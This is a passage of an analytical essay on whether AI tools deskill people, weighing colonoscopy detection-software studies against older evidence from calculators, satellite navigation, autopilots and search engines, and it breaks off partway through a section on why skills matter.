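The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

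During a colonoscopy, detection software draws a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp, sometimes with a sound, and the doctor decides whether it is one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with the software and 36.7 percent without it. But many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths.

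### A fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021. A trial at the clinics switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did about half of their colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those the same doctors had done in the three months before the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

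Before the AI software arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). That is about 60 fewer patients with adenomas detected per 1,000 (margin of error: 16 to 105).

Budzyń and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.69, adjusted for patients' age and sex, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A ratio of 1 would mean no change in the odds of finding an adenoma, which are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one.

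A lack of practice can hardly explain this. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first, and three months is a short time in a career of 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less far across the screen while the software was running, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both results are consistent with people searching less carefully when they expect help, but neither shows that they still do so when they know the software is off.

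In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a less worrying interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors may concentrate less on each frame of the video and more on exposing the whole lining or judging which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the vigilance doctors need when the software is off or wrong. This hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else.

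### Other possible causes

The trial randomised colonoscopies only after the software had arrived, so its comparison with the earlier months is an ordinary before-and-after one. Other things also changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors may have had less time for each patient or been more tired. The researchers had no records of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could have helped to test this.

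The patients also differed. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 percent of younger patients. The adjustment for age distinguished only these two groups, so it would not correct for a shift from patients in their seventies to patients in their early sixties. Zhou thinks some distortion of this sort probably remains.

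Detection rates on days when doctors used the software give another reason to doubt the deskilling explanation. The rate was 25.3 percent, lower than the 28.4 percent doctors had achieved before they had any software, although that gap could be chance. In an earlier randomised trial, the same product raised detection by about a fifth, and a similar gain would have lifted the Polish doctors to about 34 percent if nothing else had changed. Something may therefore have lowered detection on all days, such as a change in patients or workload. Doctors becoming less vigilant in general would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't rule out deskilling, but they make the other explanations more plausible.

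Most of the fall occurred at the two clinics that started highest. One fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent and the other from 29.4 to 21.0 percent, while the other two clinics fell by about 1 and 4 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the best clinics fell most, but it would explain the overall fall only if the first three months had been unusually good for the clinics as a group.

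Critics also point out that other measures did not clearly decline. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, note that advanced adenomas are the most closely linked to future cancer.

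This objection is weaker than it looks. The first measure fell by a fifth. Advanced adenomas are so rare that the margin of error for their detection rate includes a fall of nearly half. Doctors who had become less attentive might also still notice the obvious growths while missing more of the small ones.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and say the field needs trials to establish whether the effect is real. That seems right. The fall in detection is probably not just chance, but the study can't show how much of it, if any, came from using AI.

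### No clear change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again, with a target of at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so they don't come from rival groups.

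| Doctors and what they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after first using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced: adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced: polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced: polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. Neither group's unassisted detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Since they started at 28.3 percent, that interval corresponds to a final detection rate between about 23 and 31 percent. This is good evidence against a lasting fall of more than about five percentage points, but it does not rule out a fall of three or four, which would matter to a hospital.

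The Norwegian study also used a different measure. Pedersen and colleagues counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, estimating its size by comparison with an instrument. This avoids waiting for a laboratory to identify which polyps are adenomas, and it focuses on growths that are more likely to matter. But it leaves out the tiny adenomas that make up much of what doctors find only with the software's help, so doctors could have become worse at finding those without any effect on the result.

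By this measure, the software did not help the experienced doctors even while it was running. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked it, and report that some endoscopists found the sound especially disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to the boxes are unlikely to become dependent on them.

The result for the less experienced doctors is much harder to interpret. The apparent lasting gain in the table, from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, arose at least partly because three of the seven, who had all started with below-average detection rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. After adjustment for which doctor did each procedure, the odds ratio is 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. That is compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

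That odds ratio isn't adjusted for differences between the patients. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors' patients were older, with a median age of 61 instead of 56, and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in patients with that disease, so both changes could have hidden a small loss of skill. The mix of patients seen by the experienced doctors changed less.

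All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of the software can't be separated from the effect of time. The less experienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first. If they would have improved over those months without AI, then by staying level they missed out on that improvement, like the invented novices whose scores rose in a course with AI but rose more without it. The study had no group that never used the software, so it can't show whether this happened.

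### How far the results conflict

The Polish researchers tested doctors who were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian researchers tested them after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade once people stop using the tool. This would fit the view that the Polish doctors had lost attention more than ability. But the final phase of the Norwegian study lasted months, and an average over that time could hide a drop in performance in the first few weeks.

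The two studies' results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Even if both had measured the same thing, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.69 and 0.93 about 7 percent of the time, judging by their margins of error. An odds ratio of 0.8, which is within both margins, would mean a fall from about 28 to 24 percent, which is smaller than the Polish estimate but not trivial.

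A third study resembles the Polish one more closely because its doctors also alternated between working with and without the software. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had the software. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection did not decline in the rooms without the software. Doctors who began with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

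This is evidence against a steady loss over years of alternating use. But the study was not randomised, and every doctor had access to the software, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without it. The patients in the two sets of rooms may also have differed. Henry and East noted that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of patients without the software and 0.7 percent with it, and suggested that the software's boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team argues that the software would hardly have helped to find these cancers, which averaged 20.6 millimetres across, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier explanation. If so, sicker patients in the rooms without software might also have helped keep the detection rate there high.

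### A trial that would decide

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This would remove the problem of the fixed phases in Norway. But doctors who had AI first would carry any effect of it into their unassisted period, and that is the effect the researchers want to measure. The trials would therefore also need doctors who had not yet used AI, as in the staggered design that Wang and Baiocchi propose.

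American veterans' hospitals have already run most of such a trial. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that 42 facilities received detection software in a randomised rollout, while 97 others were controls. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent where doctors had the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent where they didn't.

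Budzyń and colleagues suggested that AI might look better in some trials than it is, because using it had made the doctors in the comparison group worse at working without it. That can't easily explain the gain in the American trial, because the control facilities there didn't have the software.

The missing step is to switch the software off again at a random selection of the facilities and compare their doctors, over the same weeks, with doctors who never had it. A suspended screening programme or a change in patients would then affect both groups, and the difference in detection would directly estimate the software's effect on doctors' skill. Testing doctors in the first week without the software and again several months later would help to distinguish a habit that soon passes from a real loss of skill. Recording withdrawal times would show whether they had begun to hurry.

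By a simple estimate, the trial would need about 1,900 unassisted colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 24 percent. In practice it would need more, because colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results. The veterans' hospitals do about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so they could run such a trial. But they have already used the results to justify buying the software for every facility, which leaves them without a group of doctors who have never had it.

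Jason Dominitz, who led the American study, still considers deskilling an open question. He compares the software to blind-spot indicators in cars, which drivers may come to depend on but which may also prevent accidents.

### Other professions

Few studies elsewhere in medicine have made this kind of measurement. Sánchez's review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), bases its main findings on nine studies of AI in diagnosis. Only the Polish study measured doctors' unassisted performance after they had used AI routinely, and Sánchez classes its result as a "signal", meaning a finding that still needs testing. The search was selective and done by one person, so it may have missed other studies.

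Research on radiologists has more often measured how they perform with AI, including when its advice is wrong, than how they perform without it afterwards. The large Swedish mammography trial, for example, did not test the radiologists after taking the AI away.

Research on software has a similar gap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found that evidence on deskilling among programmers was limited to self-reports and industry data on their output. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news article first published by *Nature*, cites the Anthropic experiment on learning a programming library alongside the Polish study as evidence of deskilling. But the Anthropic experiment is evidence that people can fail to gain a skill, not that experienced programmers lose one. METR had trouble getting developers to work without AI, which suggests that a proper test of skill loss would be hard to run.

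A clearer case of skill loss involves older software without AI. Lenharo describes research published in 2018 by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Lack of practice is a much more plausible explanation here than for the Polish result, because the software had been doing the accountants' work for years.

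Professional Go players and some customer-support agents, however, got better at working without AI after using it, perhaps because it showed them good work to learn from. By contrast, when AI draws a box around a polyp during a colonoscopy, the doctor sees where to look but gets little guidance on how to search the rest of the bowel.

### What health workers fear

Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77 percent of doctors and 70 percent of nurses in the publisher's survey were concerned about deskilling through over-reliance on AI. The market research firm Ipsos questioned 355 American clinicians and 254 patients for the survey in March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026).

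These figures measure worry, and nobody tested the respondents' skills. Many may not have been worried about their own skills. About 68 percent of the patients were also concerned about deskilling, though they have no clinical skills to lose, so the answers probably reflect fears about the health professions in general.

The figure also depends on what counts as concern. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) puts it at 88 percent of doctors, but this includes those who were only mildly concerned about losing skills. Doctors with less than ten years in practice were more concerned. In American veterans' hospitals, where doctors were using detection software, only a quarter of the 124 endoscopists surveyed worried about relying on it too much.

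## What earlier tools did to skill: calculators, satellite navigation, autopilots and search

When pocket calculators spread in the 1970s, critics warned that children would lose the ability to do arithmetic, much as doctors now worry about losing skills to AI. The evidence on older tools is mixed, though people often cite the calculator as proof that such fears are unfounded. Without a calculator, pupils who had learned with one mostly did as well as other pupils. People who rely on satellite navigation tend to know less about their surroundings, though it's unclear how much the device causes this. Airline pilots in a simulator had more trouble keeping track of a flight than handling the aircraft.

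### Calculators

Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies of handheld calculators in 1986, and Ellington pooled another 54 in 2003. The studies compared pupils who used calculators in mathematics lessons with pupils who didn't. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reports both sets of results together. The figures below are on the same scale as Cohen's *d*, and positive figures favour the calculator group.

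| What pupils did | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations, without a calculator in the test | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculations, with a calculator in the test | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |

The first row shows something close to a skilling effect. A gain of 0.14 would move an average pupil to about the 55th percentile, and −0.02 is effectively zero. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises both meta-analyses as showing that calculators improved skills. That is fair for Ellington's broader measure of "operational skills", where the gain in tests without a calculator was 0.17. For plain calculation, it is safer to say that calculators did no harm on average.

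But the pupils in these studies still did sums by hand. Hembree's dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), which first reported the 79 studies, found the benefit when teachers used calculators alongside traditional mathematics teaching. The results therefore provide little evidence of what would happen to children who used a calculator for every sum and never learned another method.

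The one exception to the good results was in Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten. Sustained calculator use in that grade went with worse basic skills (−0.15, from seven studies), perhaps because children of that age are often still learning written multiplication and division. One bad result among a dozen school grades could also be chance, but Hodgen found a similar pattern in an international comparison from 2007. In Year 5, the English equivalent of Grade 4, countries with unrestricted calculator use had lower attainment than countries that restricted or banned calculators. In Year 9, countries with unrestricted use did better than those with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is only modest support for the Grade 4 result.

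The two meta-analyses also disagree about weaker pupils. Hembree and Dessart found a slight loss among low attainers when they worked without calculators (−0.11), which could be due to chance. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000), an earlier version of the 2003 analysis, found that low-ability pupils of all ages got better at paper-and-pencil work. High-ability pupils, and average pupils up to Grade 8, got neither better nor worse.

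The longest calculator use in this research was in an English project called Calculator-Aware Number, in which some children had calculators throughout primary school. In a 1998 follow-up study, Ruthven found that these children understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it than a control group. They also used calculators less and did more arithmetic in their heads. This doesn't fit Krakauer's classification of the calculator as a tool that leaves people no better off once it is gone.

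Calculators alone don't explain the project schools' success, however. Teachers there encouraged children from an early age to invent their own mental methods, taught them to break numbers into easier parts, and expected them to judge when to use a calculator. In the other schools, children had daily rounds of "quickfire calculation" and learned to give up on mental arithmetic if they couldn't do it at once. A different five-year English study found lower attainment both among pupils who rarely had access to calculators and among those who had access on most days. Hodgen and colleagues conclude that primary pupils shouldn't use calculators every day, and that teachers should show them how to estimate answers so they can check the calculator's result.

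Nobody knows much about how long the effects last. Most of the researchers in Ellington's analysis tested pupils straight after the lessons. Too few tested them again later to show whether the skills had lasted, and too few tested whether pupils could use the skills in other subjects.

### Satellite navigation

Drivers who follow spoken directions don't have to work out where they are or notice landmarks. They might therefore fail to learn a particular route, which hardly matters if the device always works, or they might gradually get worse at finding their way anywhere. The second possibility is more worrying and much harder to test.

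Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They interviewed each person to estimate how many hours they had ever used satellite navigation, then gave everyone two virtual mazes to solve without it.

In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform in a landscape of mountains, trees and pyramids. The paths came in six pairs, and people learned which path in each pair held an object. Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently. Someone using a mental map, who had learned that an object lay a little to the right of the pyramids, could still find it. Someone relying on habit, who had learned to turn left on seeing the pyramids, would take the wrong path.

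People who had used satellite navigation for more hours relied less on a mental map at the first attempt after the change (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). They learned both mazes as quickly as anyone else. These correlations are weak, as −0.22 means that hours of use account for about 5 percent of the variation between people.

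Bad navigators may also use satellite navigation more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But these ratings were a poor guide to performance in the mazes. They had no clear relation to any result in the second maze, and in the first, people who thought they had a good sense of direction learned faster but did worse once the paths had changed. So weak navigators may well have used the device more without thinking of themselves as weak.

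About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned a follow-up, and many of the others had moved away or could not be reached. People who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime tended to decline more in drawing maps (a correlation of −0.52) and on the second attempt after the paths changed (−0.68). With so few people, the margin of error on the second figure runs from −0.91 to −0.10. Hours of use had almost no correlation with changes on the first attempt (0.05). Seven of the 22 correlations in the follow-up passed a lenient significance test, all in the direction of harm. That is more than chance would usually produce, but 13 people are too few to settle the matter. Dahmani and Bohbot describe the decline as one in memory that depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain, but they inferred this from the mazes and did not scan anyone.

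Later research has not clarified much. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and could pool the numbers from 18. People who used satellite navigation more knew less about their surroundings (−0.18) and rated their sense of direction lower (−0.25). Using it more had no clear link with how well people found their way (0.07, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.41). Miola and colleagues judged 69 percent of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

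The results depended heavily on the kind of study. All five studies that asked people how much they used satellite navigation found that heavier users knew less about their surroundings. Of the six experiments that had people use a device, two found that they knew less afterward, two found that they knew more, and two found no difference. If the devices caused most of the gap between heavier and lighter users, the experiments ought to agree more. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, since an experiment lasting an afternoon can't reproduce the effects of following directions for ten years.

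*How is GPS used?* notes that people who rely heavily on satellite navigation also tend to be more anxious about getting lost and less inclined to explore. Lack of practice could cause this, but a nervous temperament could also lead people to rely on the device. A study covered by Dolan (2024) in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* found no sign that reliance on satellite navigation affected people's ability to find their way.

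Age may matter too. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that, among healthy older drivers, heavier GPS users rated their sense of direction lower but navigated no worse when tested. The researchers suggest that these drivers had developed their abilities before the devices became common. If so, learning to navigate before using GPS may preserve the skill, and people who have always had GPS may never acquire it. This remains a guess because the study did not follow a younger group.

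The design of the device may also matter. According to *Get the unbalance right*, navigation aids that help people build a mental map seem to make them better at finding their way without reducing what they learn about the place.

### Autopilots

Airlines have automated more of a skilled job, and for longer, than almost any other employer. Pilots on modern airliners spend much of their time supervising the systems that fly the plane. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how this had affected pilots' ability to fly by hand.

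According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation while researchers counted how often they strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course. With the autopilot off, a pilot works the controls but still follows instructions from a computer called the flight director. With that off too, the pilot has to work out what to do from the instruments. In the hardest condition, pilots also had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

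The pilots' handling of the controls and reading of the instruments held up fairly well, but their thinking did not hold up as well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had trouble with tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. They also had trouble diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

The result fits the older research on disuse, in which people lost mental skills faster than physical ones. Bainbridge expected operators who only watch a machine to lose their manual control skills, but these pilots had mostly kept theirs and had more difficulty keeping a mental picture of the flight.

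But the study is a weaker test of skill loss than people often assume. The researchers tested the pilots once, after years of flying with automation, and had no comparable group who had flown without it. Keeping track of a flight's position mentally is hard, and the pilots may never have been very good at it. A better study would test pilots more than once and compare those who fly similar routes for airlines with different rules about automation.

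Accidents were the aviation industry's main reason to act. In 2009, the automatic systems on Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings over the Atlantic and handed control to the crew, who then stalled the aircraft. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as a case of skill degradation. But according to the official report, one contributing cause was that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, which is closer to never-skilling (not acquiring a skill) than to deskilling (losing one).

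The airlines' trade association, IATA, has since advised pilots to practise flying by hand regularly. In February 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was drafting guidelines that suggested more opportunities for manual flying, according to *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022). The FAA issued the final version, *Flightpath Management* (2022), that November. It covers manual flying, managing automated systems and monitoring the flight, and its recommendations to airlines and training centres are voluntary.

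If Casner and colleagues are right, though, the kind of manual practice matters. A pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day but leaves the flight director and map display on mainly practises the skill that lasts best. To practise the skills that fade more, the pilot would have to work out the aircraft's position and next move before looking at the display.

Other professions have begun to borrow the idea. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons in training use AI but maintain their ability to work without it, with periodic tests. Aviation offers a precedent for this policy, but the available studies don't show how much skill the policy has preserved there.

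### Search engines, cameras and shopping lists

In 2011, Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember less of what they expect to look up again. Journalists called this the "Google effect", and many people took it to mean that search engines were damaging memory.

One of the failed attempts to replicate the result came from the Social Sciences Replication Project, published in 2018, in which a large team repeated experiments from leading journals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* now cites the 2011 paper only as part of the subject's history, not as evidence.

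Even if the Google effect were perfectly reliable, it would apply only to facts people expect to find again. To show that search engines weaken memory in general, researchers would have to give long-term users and non-users something new to learn, with no prospect of looking it up, and find that the users remembered less. That would be very difficult now, since hardly anyone has avoided search engines for years, and those who have are unusual in other ways.

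Narrow effects of the same kind also occur with other tools. *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025) describes a 2018 study in which museum visitors who photographed objects later remembered them less well. The psychologist Lauren Richmond gives the example of someone who writes a shopping list, leaves it at home and is then worse off than if they had planned to remember the items. In a 2019 experiment, people typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers secretly added a word, people were highly confident that it had been on the original list. These problems come from relying on a particular photograph or list, and nobody in these experiments became worse at remembering in general.

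### Plato's complaint about writing

The oldest complaint of this kind is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who refuses the gift of writing. The king predicts that people will stop exercising their memories and rely on written marks instead. He also predicts that they will read a great deal without being taught, and so seem wise while knowing very little.

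The first prediction probably came true in a limited way. Where books are cheap, few people learn long poems or speeches by heart, and most would find it hard to start. But no one measured memory before and after writing spread, so nobody can say how much memory people lost, or whether they lost anything beyond the practised skill of memorising. Frankel notes that writing something down can even help a person remember it. Writing also brought gains, from written law to science, so large that hardly anyone would give it up to recover that skill.

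His second prediction is closer to current worries about AI because it concerns people who have the words without understanding them. A reader has to follow a book's argument to repeat it convincingly, but someone can hand in a chatbot's essay without reading it.

### Technology in old age

The largest body of hopeful evidence is a meta-analysis of 57 studies of older adults by Benge and Scullin (2025), which found that users of digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* presents this as support for "technological reserve", the idea that using technology helps preserve cognitive ability, over "digital dementia", the idea that it damages that ability.

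The result is good evidence against a large harm to older people in general. It is weaker evidence of a benefit, since a failing memory can also make people give up their computers. Suppose that 1,000 people aged 70 all use computers, and 100 of them begin to develop an impairment unrelated to technology. Half of those 100 stop using computers because they find them confusing, and 90 of the 900 healthy people stop for other reasons. Then 50 of the 860 people who still use computers are impaired (about 6 percent), compared with 50 of the 140 who stopped (about 36 percent). Computer use would seem to cut the risk to about a sixth, even though it had no effect.

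Income and education could have a similar effect, since richer and better-educated people tend to be healthier and own more devices. Adjusting for such differences helps, as does following people who start out healthy. But mental decline often begins years before diagnosis, and people may already be using computers less during those years.

Unlike the other research on tools, the meta-analysis also measured cognitive impairment, and a person without impairment can still be unable to do long division or read a map. Most people in the studies grew up without computers and built their skills in other ways, so their good health in old age can't show what happens to a child who has a chatbot from the age of six.

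### How far the record applies to generative AI

The argument from past technologies is that people have predicted mental decline from every important new tool, the decline has been small or absent, and so it will probably be small with AI. This gives us some reason not to panic. The average results for calculators and the studies of older people both support the argument, and they rest on far more data than any study of AI and skill.

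But the tools differ in how much of a task they leave to the person.

| Tool | What it takes over | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Carrying out a calculation | Choosing the calculation and judging the answer |
| Paper map | Recording how a place is laid out | Finding one's position, choosing a route and following it |
| Satellite navigation | Finding the position, choosing the route and announcing each turn | Choosing the destination and obeying the directions |
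| Search engine | Finding pages | Choosing, reading and combining them |
| Generative AI | Potentially all the steps from the question to a finished answer | Asking, and deciding whether to accept the answer |

If a school needs to move 143 pupils in coaches with 52 seats each, a pupil with a calculator has to realise that this is a division, enter it, get 2.75 and see that the school needs three coaches. A pupil with a chatbot can paste in the question and copy down the answer. The pupil with the calculator still does the part of the problem that most resembles mathematics outside school, and pupils who used calculators got slightly better at problem solving.

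AI may do more harm than earlier tools because it can also compose people's thoughts for them, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes this as a hypothesis that still has only early and limited support. That seems fair, though satellite navigation and cockpit displays offer some indirect support too. Both do more than store information or calculate, since they keep track of the situation and show the user what to do next, and they are the older tools with the most worrying results. The pattern isn't perfect, because autopilots also took over handling the aircraft and pilots mostly kept that skill.

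The results for calculators also depended on teachers who went on teaching arithmetic. A school that kept its ordinary writing lessons and added some work with AI might reasonably hope for a similar result, but a school whose pupils quietly used AI for all their homework could not. So far, the results for AI look worse. In the main trials that could be compared on this scale, people who had practised with AI scored 0.2 to 0.7 lower on the later test, while the average for calculators was about zero. However, most of the AI trials were much shorter, and many gave people a chatbot with no accompanying teaching.

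AI also affects a wider range of skills than earlier tools did. In an opinion piece for Work Shift, Richard Smith and Arafat Kabir point out that calculators affected arithmetic and search engines affected memory and research, while AI affects reasoning, writing, analysis, coding and decisions all at once. A child who used a calculator too much in 1985 still practised building an argument by writing history essays unaided. Today the same program can do the sums and write the essay. Smith and Kabir also say that calculators significantly eroded mental arithmetic when schools introduced them too early, but they cite no study for this. The Grade 4 result is the nearest support for it here.

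Calculators are also more reliable than AI. A calculator gives the right answer if someone enters the right sum, and a rough estimate will catch most typing errors. An AI's mistakes are harder to catch without some skill at the task. It is therefore safer to let arithmetic skills fade when using a calculator than to let reasoning skills fade when using an AI.

The record of earlier tools may be too pessimistic a guide to AI in one respect. Calculators and autopilots do their tasks without explaining them, whereas an AI system can explain a method, set an exercise and comment on the attempt. The people who practised writing cover letters with AI learned more than those who practised alone, which the history of autopilots and satellite navigation would not have led us to expect.

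Frankel describes an experiment that compared AI directly with an older tool. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun had about 1,100 people research how to plant a vegetable garden, using either ordinary web search or ChatGPT, and then write a short piece of advice. The ChatGPT users tended to write less and include fewer facts. Melumad and Yun think this is because ChatGPT had already combined the information, while the people using search had to do that themselves. The written advice is only indirect evidence of how much people learned. A better test would have been to question both groups a week later, for example about when to sow carrots.

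## Which losses of skill matter, and to whom

Whether losing a skill harms someone depends on what they needed it for. Many adults can no longer do the long division they learned at school and are no worse off, but a pilot who can no longer keep track of an aircraft's position has lost a skill that might one day save lives.

In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, a 2025 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah sorts deskilling by its results. Erosive deskilling weakens basic abilities and brings no benefit in return. Constitutive deskilling weakens capacities that he thinks make people human, such as judgement, imagination and empathy. He considers most other deskilling benign in the long run.

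These categories are hard to apply in advance, because someone deciding whether to give up a skill can't yet know the consequences. It is easier to ask why they might want to keep it. The tool may fail or be withdrawn. They may need the skill to check the tool's work or to learn something harder. They may also value using the skill for its own sake.

### If the tool fails

The US Naval Academy brought back basic navigation by the stars after years of neglect, because it feared that an enemy could jam satellite signals. Most sailors will never use a sextant at sea, but Appiah argues that a few who can may be enough to keep a fleet on course. He calls these reserve skills. Their loss would matter more to the fleet than to most individual sailors. Telegraph operators, by contrast, had no use for Morse code once the telegraph lines had gone.

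The harm a failure does matters more than how often the tool fails. The invented office workers scored 17 points higher with AI than if they had never used it, and 11 points lower on days when it failed. Their average score is therefore higher with AI unless it fails on more than 17/(17 + 11), or 61 percent, of days. But if failures come in emergencies, when each lost point does 100 times as much damage, that threshold falls to 17/(17 + 1,100), or about 1.5 percent of days.

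Appiah applies the same averaging to colonoscopy, arguing that doctors should use detection software even if it makes them slightly worse when they work without it, because it raised detection by roughly 20 percent in pooled data from 24,000 patients. His argument is reasonable where the software is nearly always running. But he goes too far in calling the benefit plain, since no randomised trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancers or deaths.

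### Checking the tool's work

Medical students need some skill of their own to use a chatbot safely. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which students made less accurate diagnoses with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer reflected whether they were right. Tsim and colleagues also cite a survey of graduate medical trainees in which 85.5 percent already used AI tools, but 97.1 percent reported no formal teaching about AI.

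People don't need the skill for this purpose if something else can do the checking, as a computer can for a formal proof.

Appiah expects expertise to move from producing work to judging it. He cites a 2024 study in which programmers using an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. This shift works only if people who have stopped writing code can still judge it well. Beginners seem to need practice writing code, since the programmers who learned a new library with AI did worst at finding bugs. Experienced programmers may keep their ability to spot errors much longer.

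### Learning something harder

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. The theorem is that two cubes can't add up to another cube, and likewise for all higher powers. He looked at the gaps between successive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the gaps are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are 6 and 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking the gaps between *n*th powers always leads to a constant, and that the constant is *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6).

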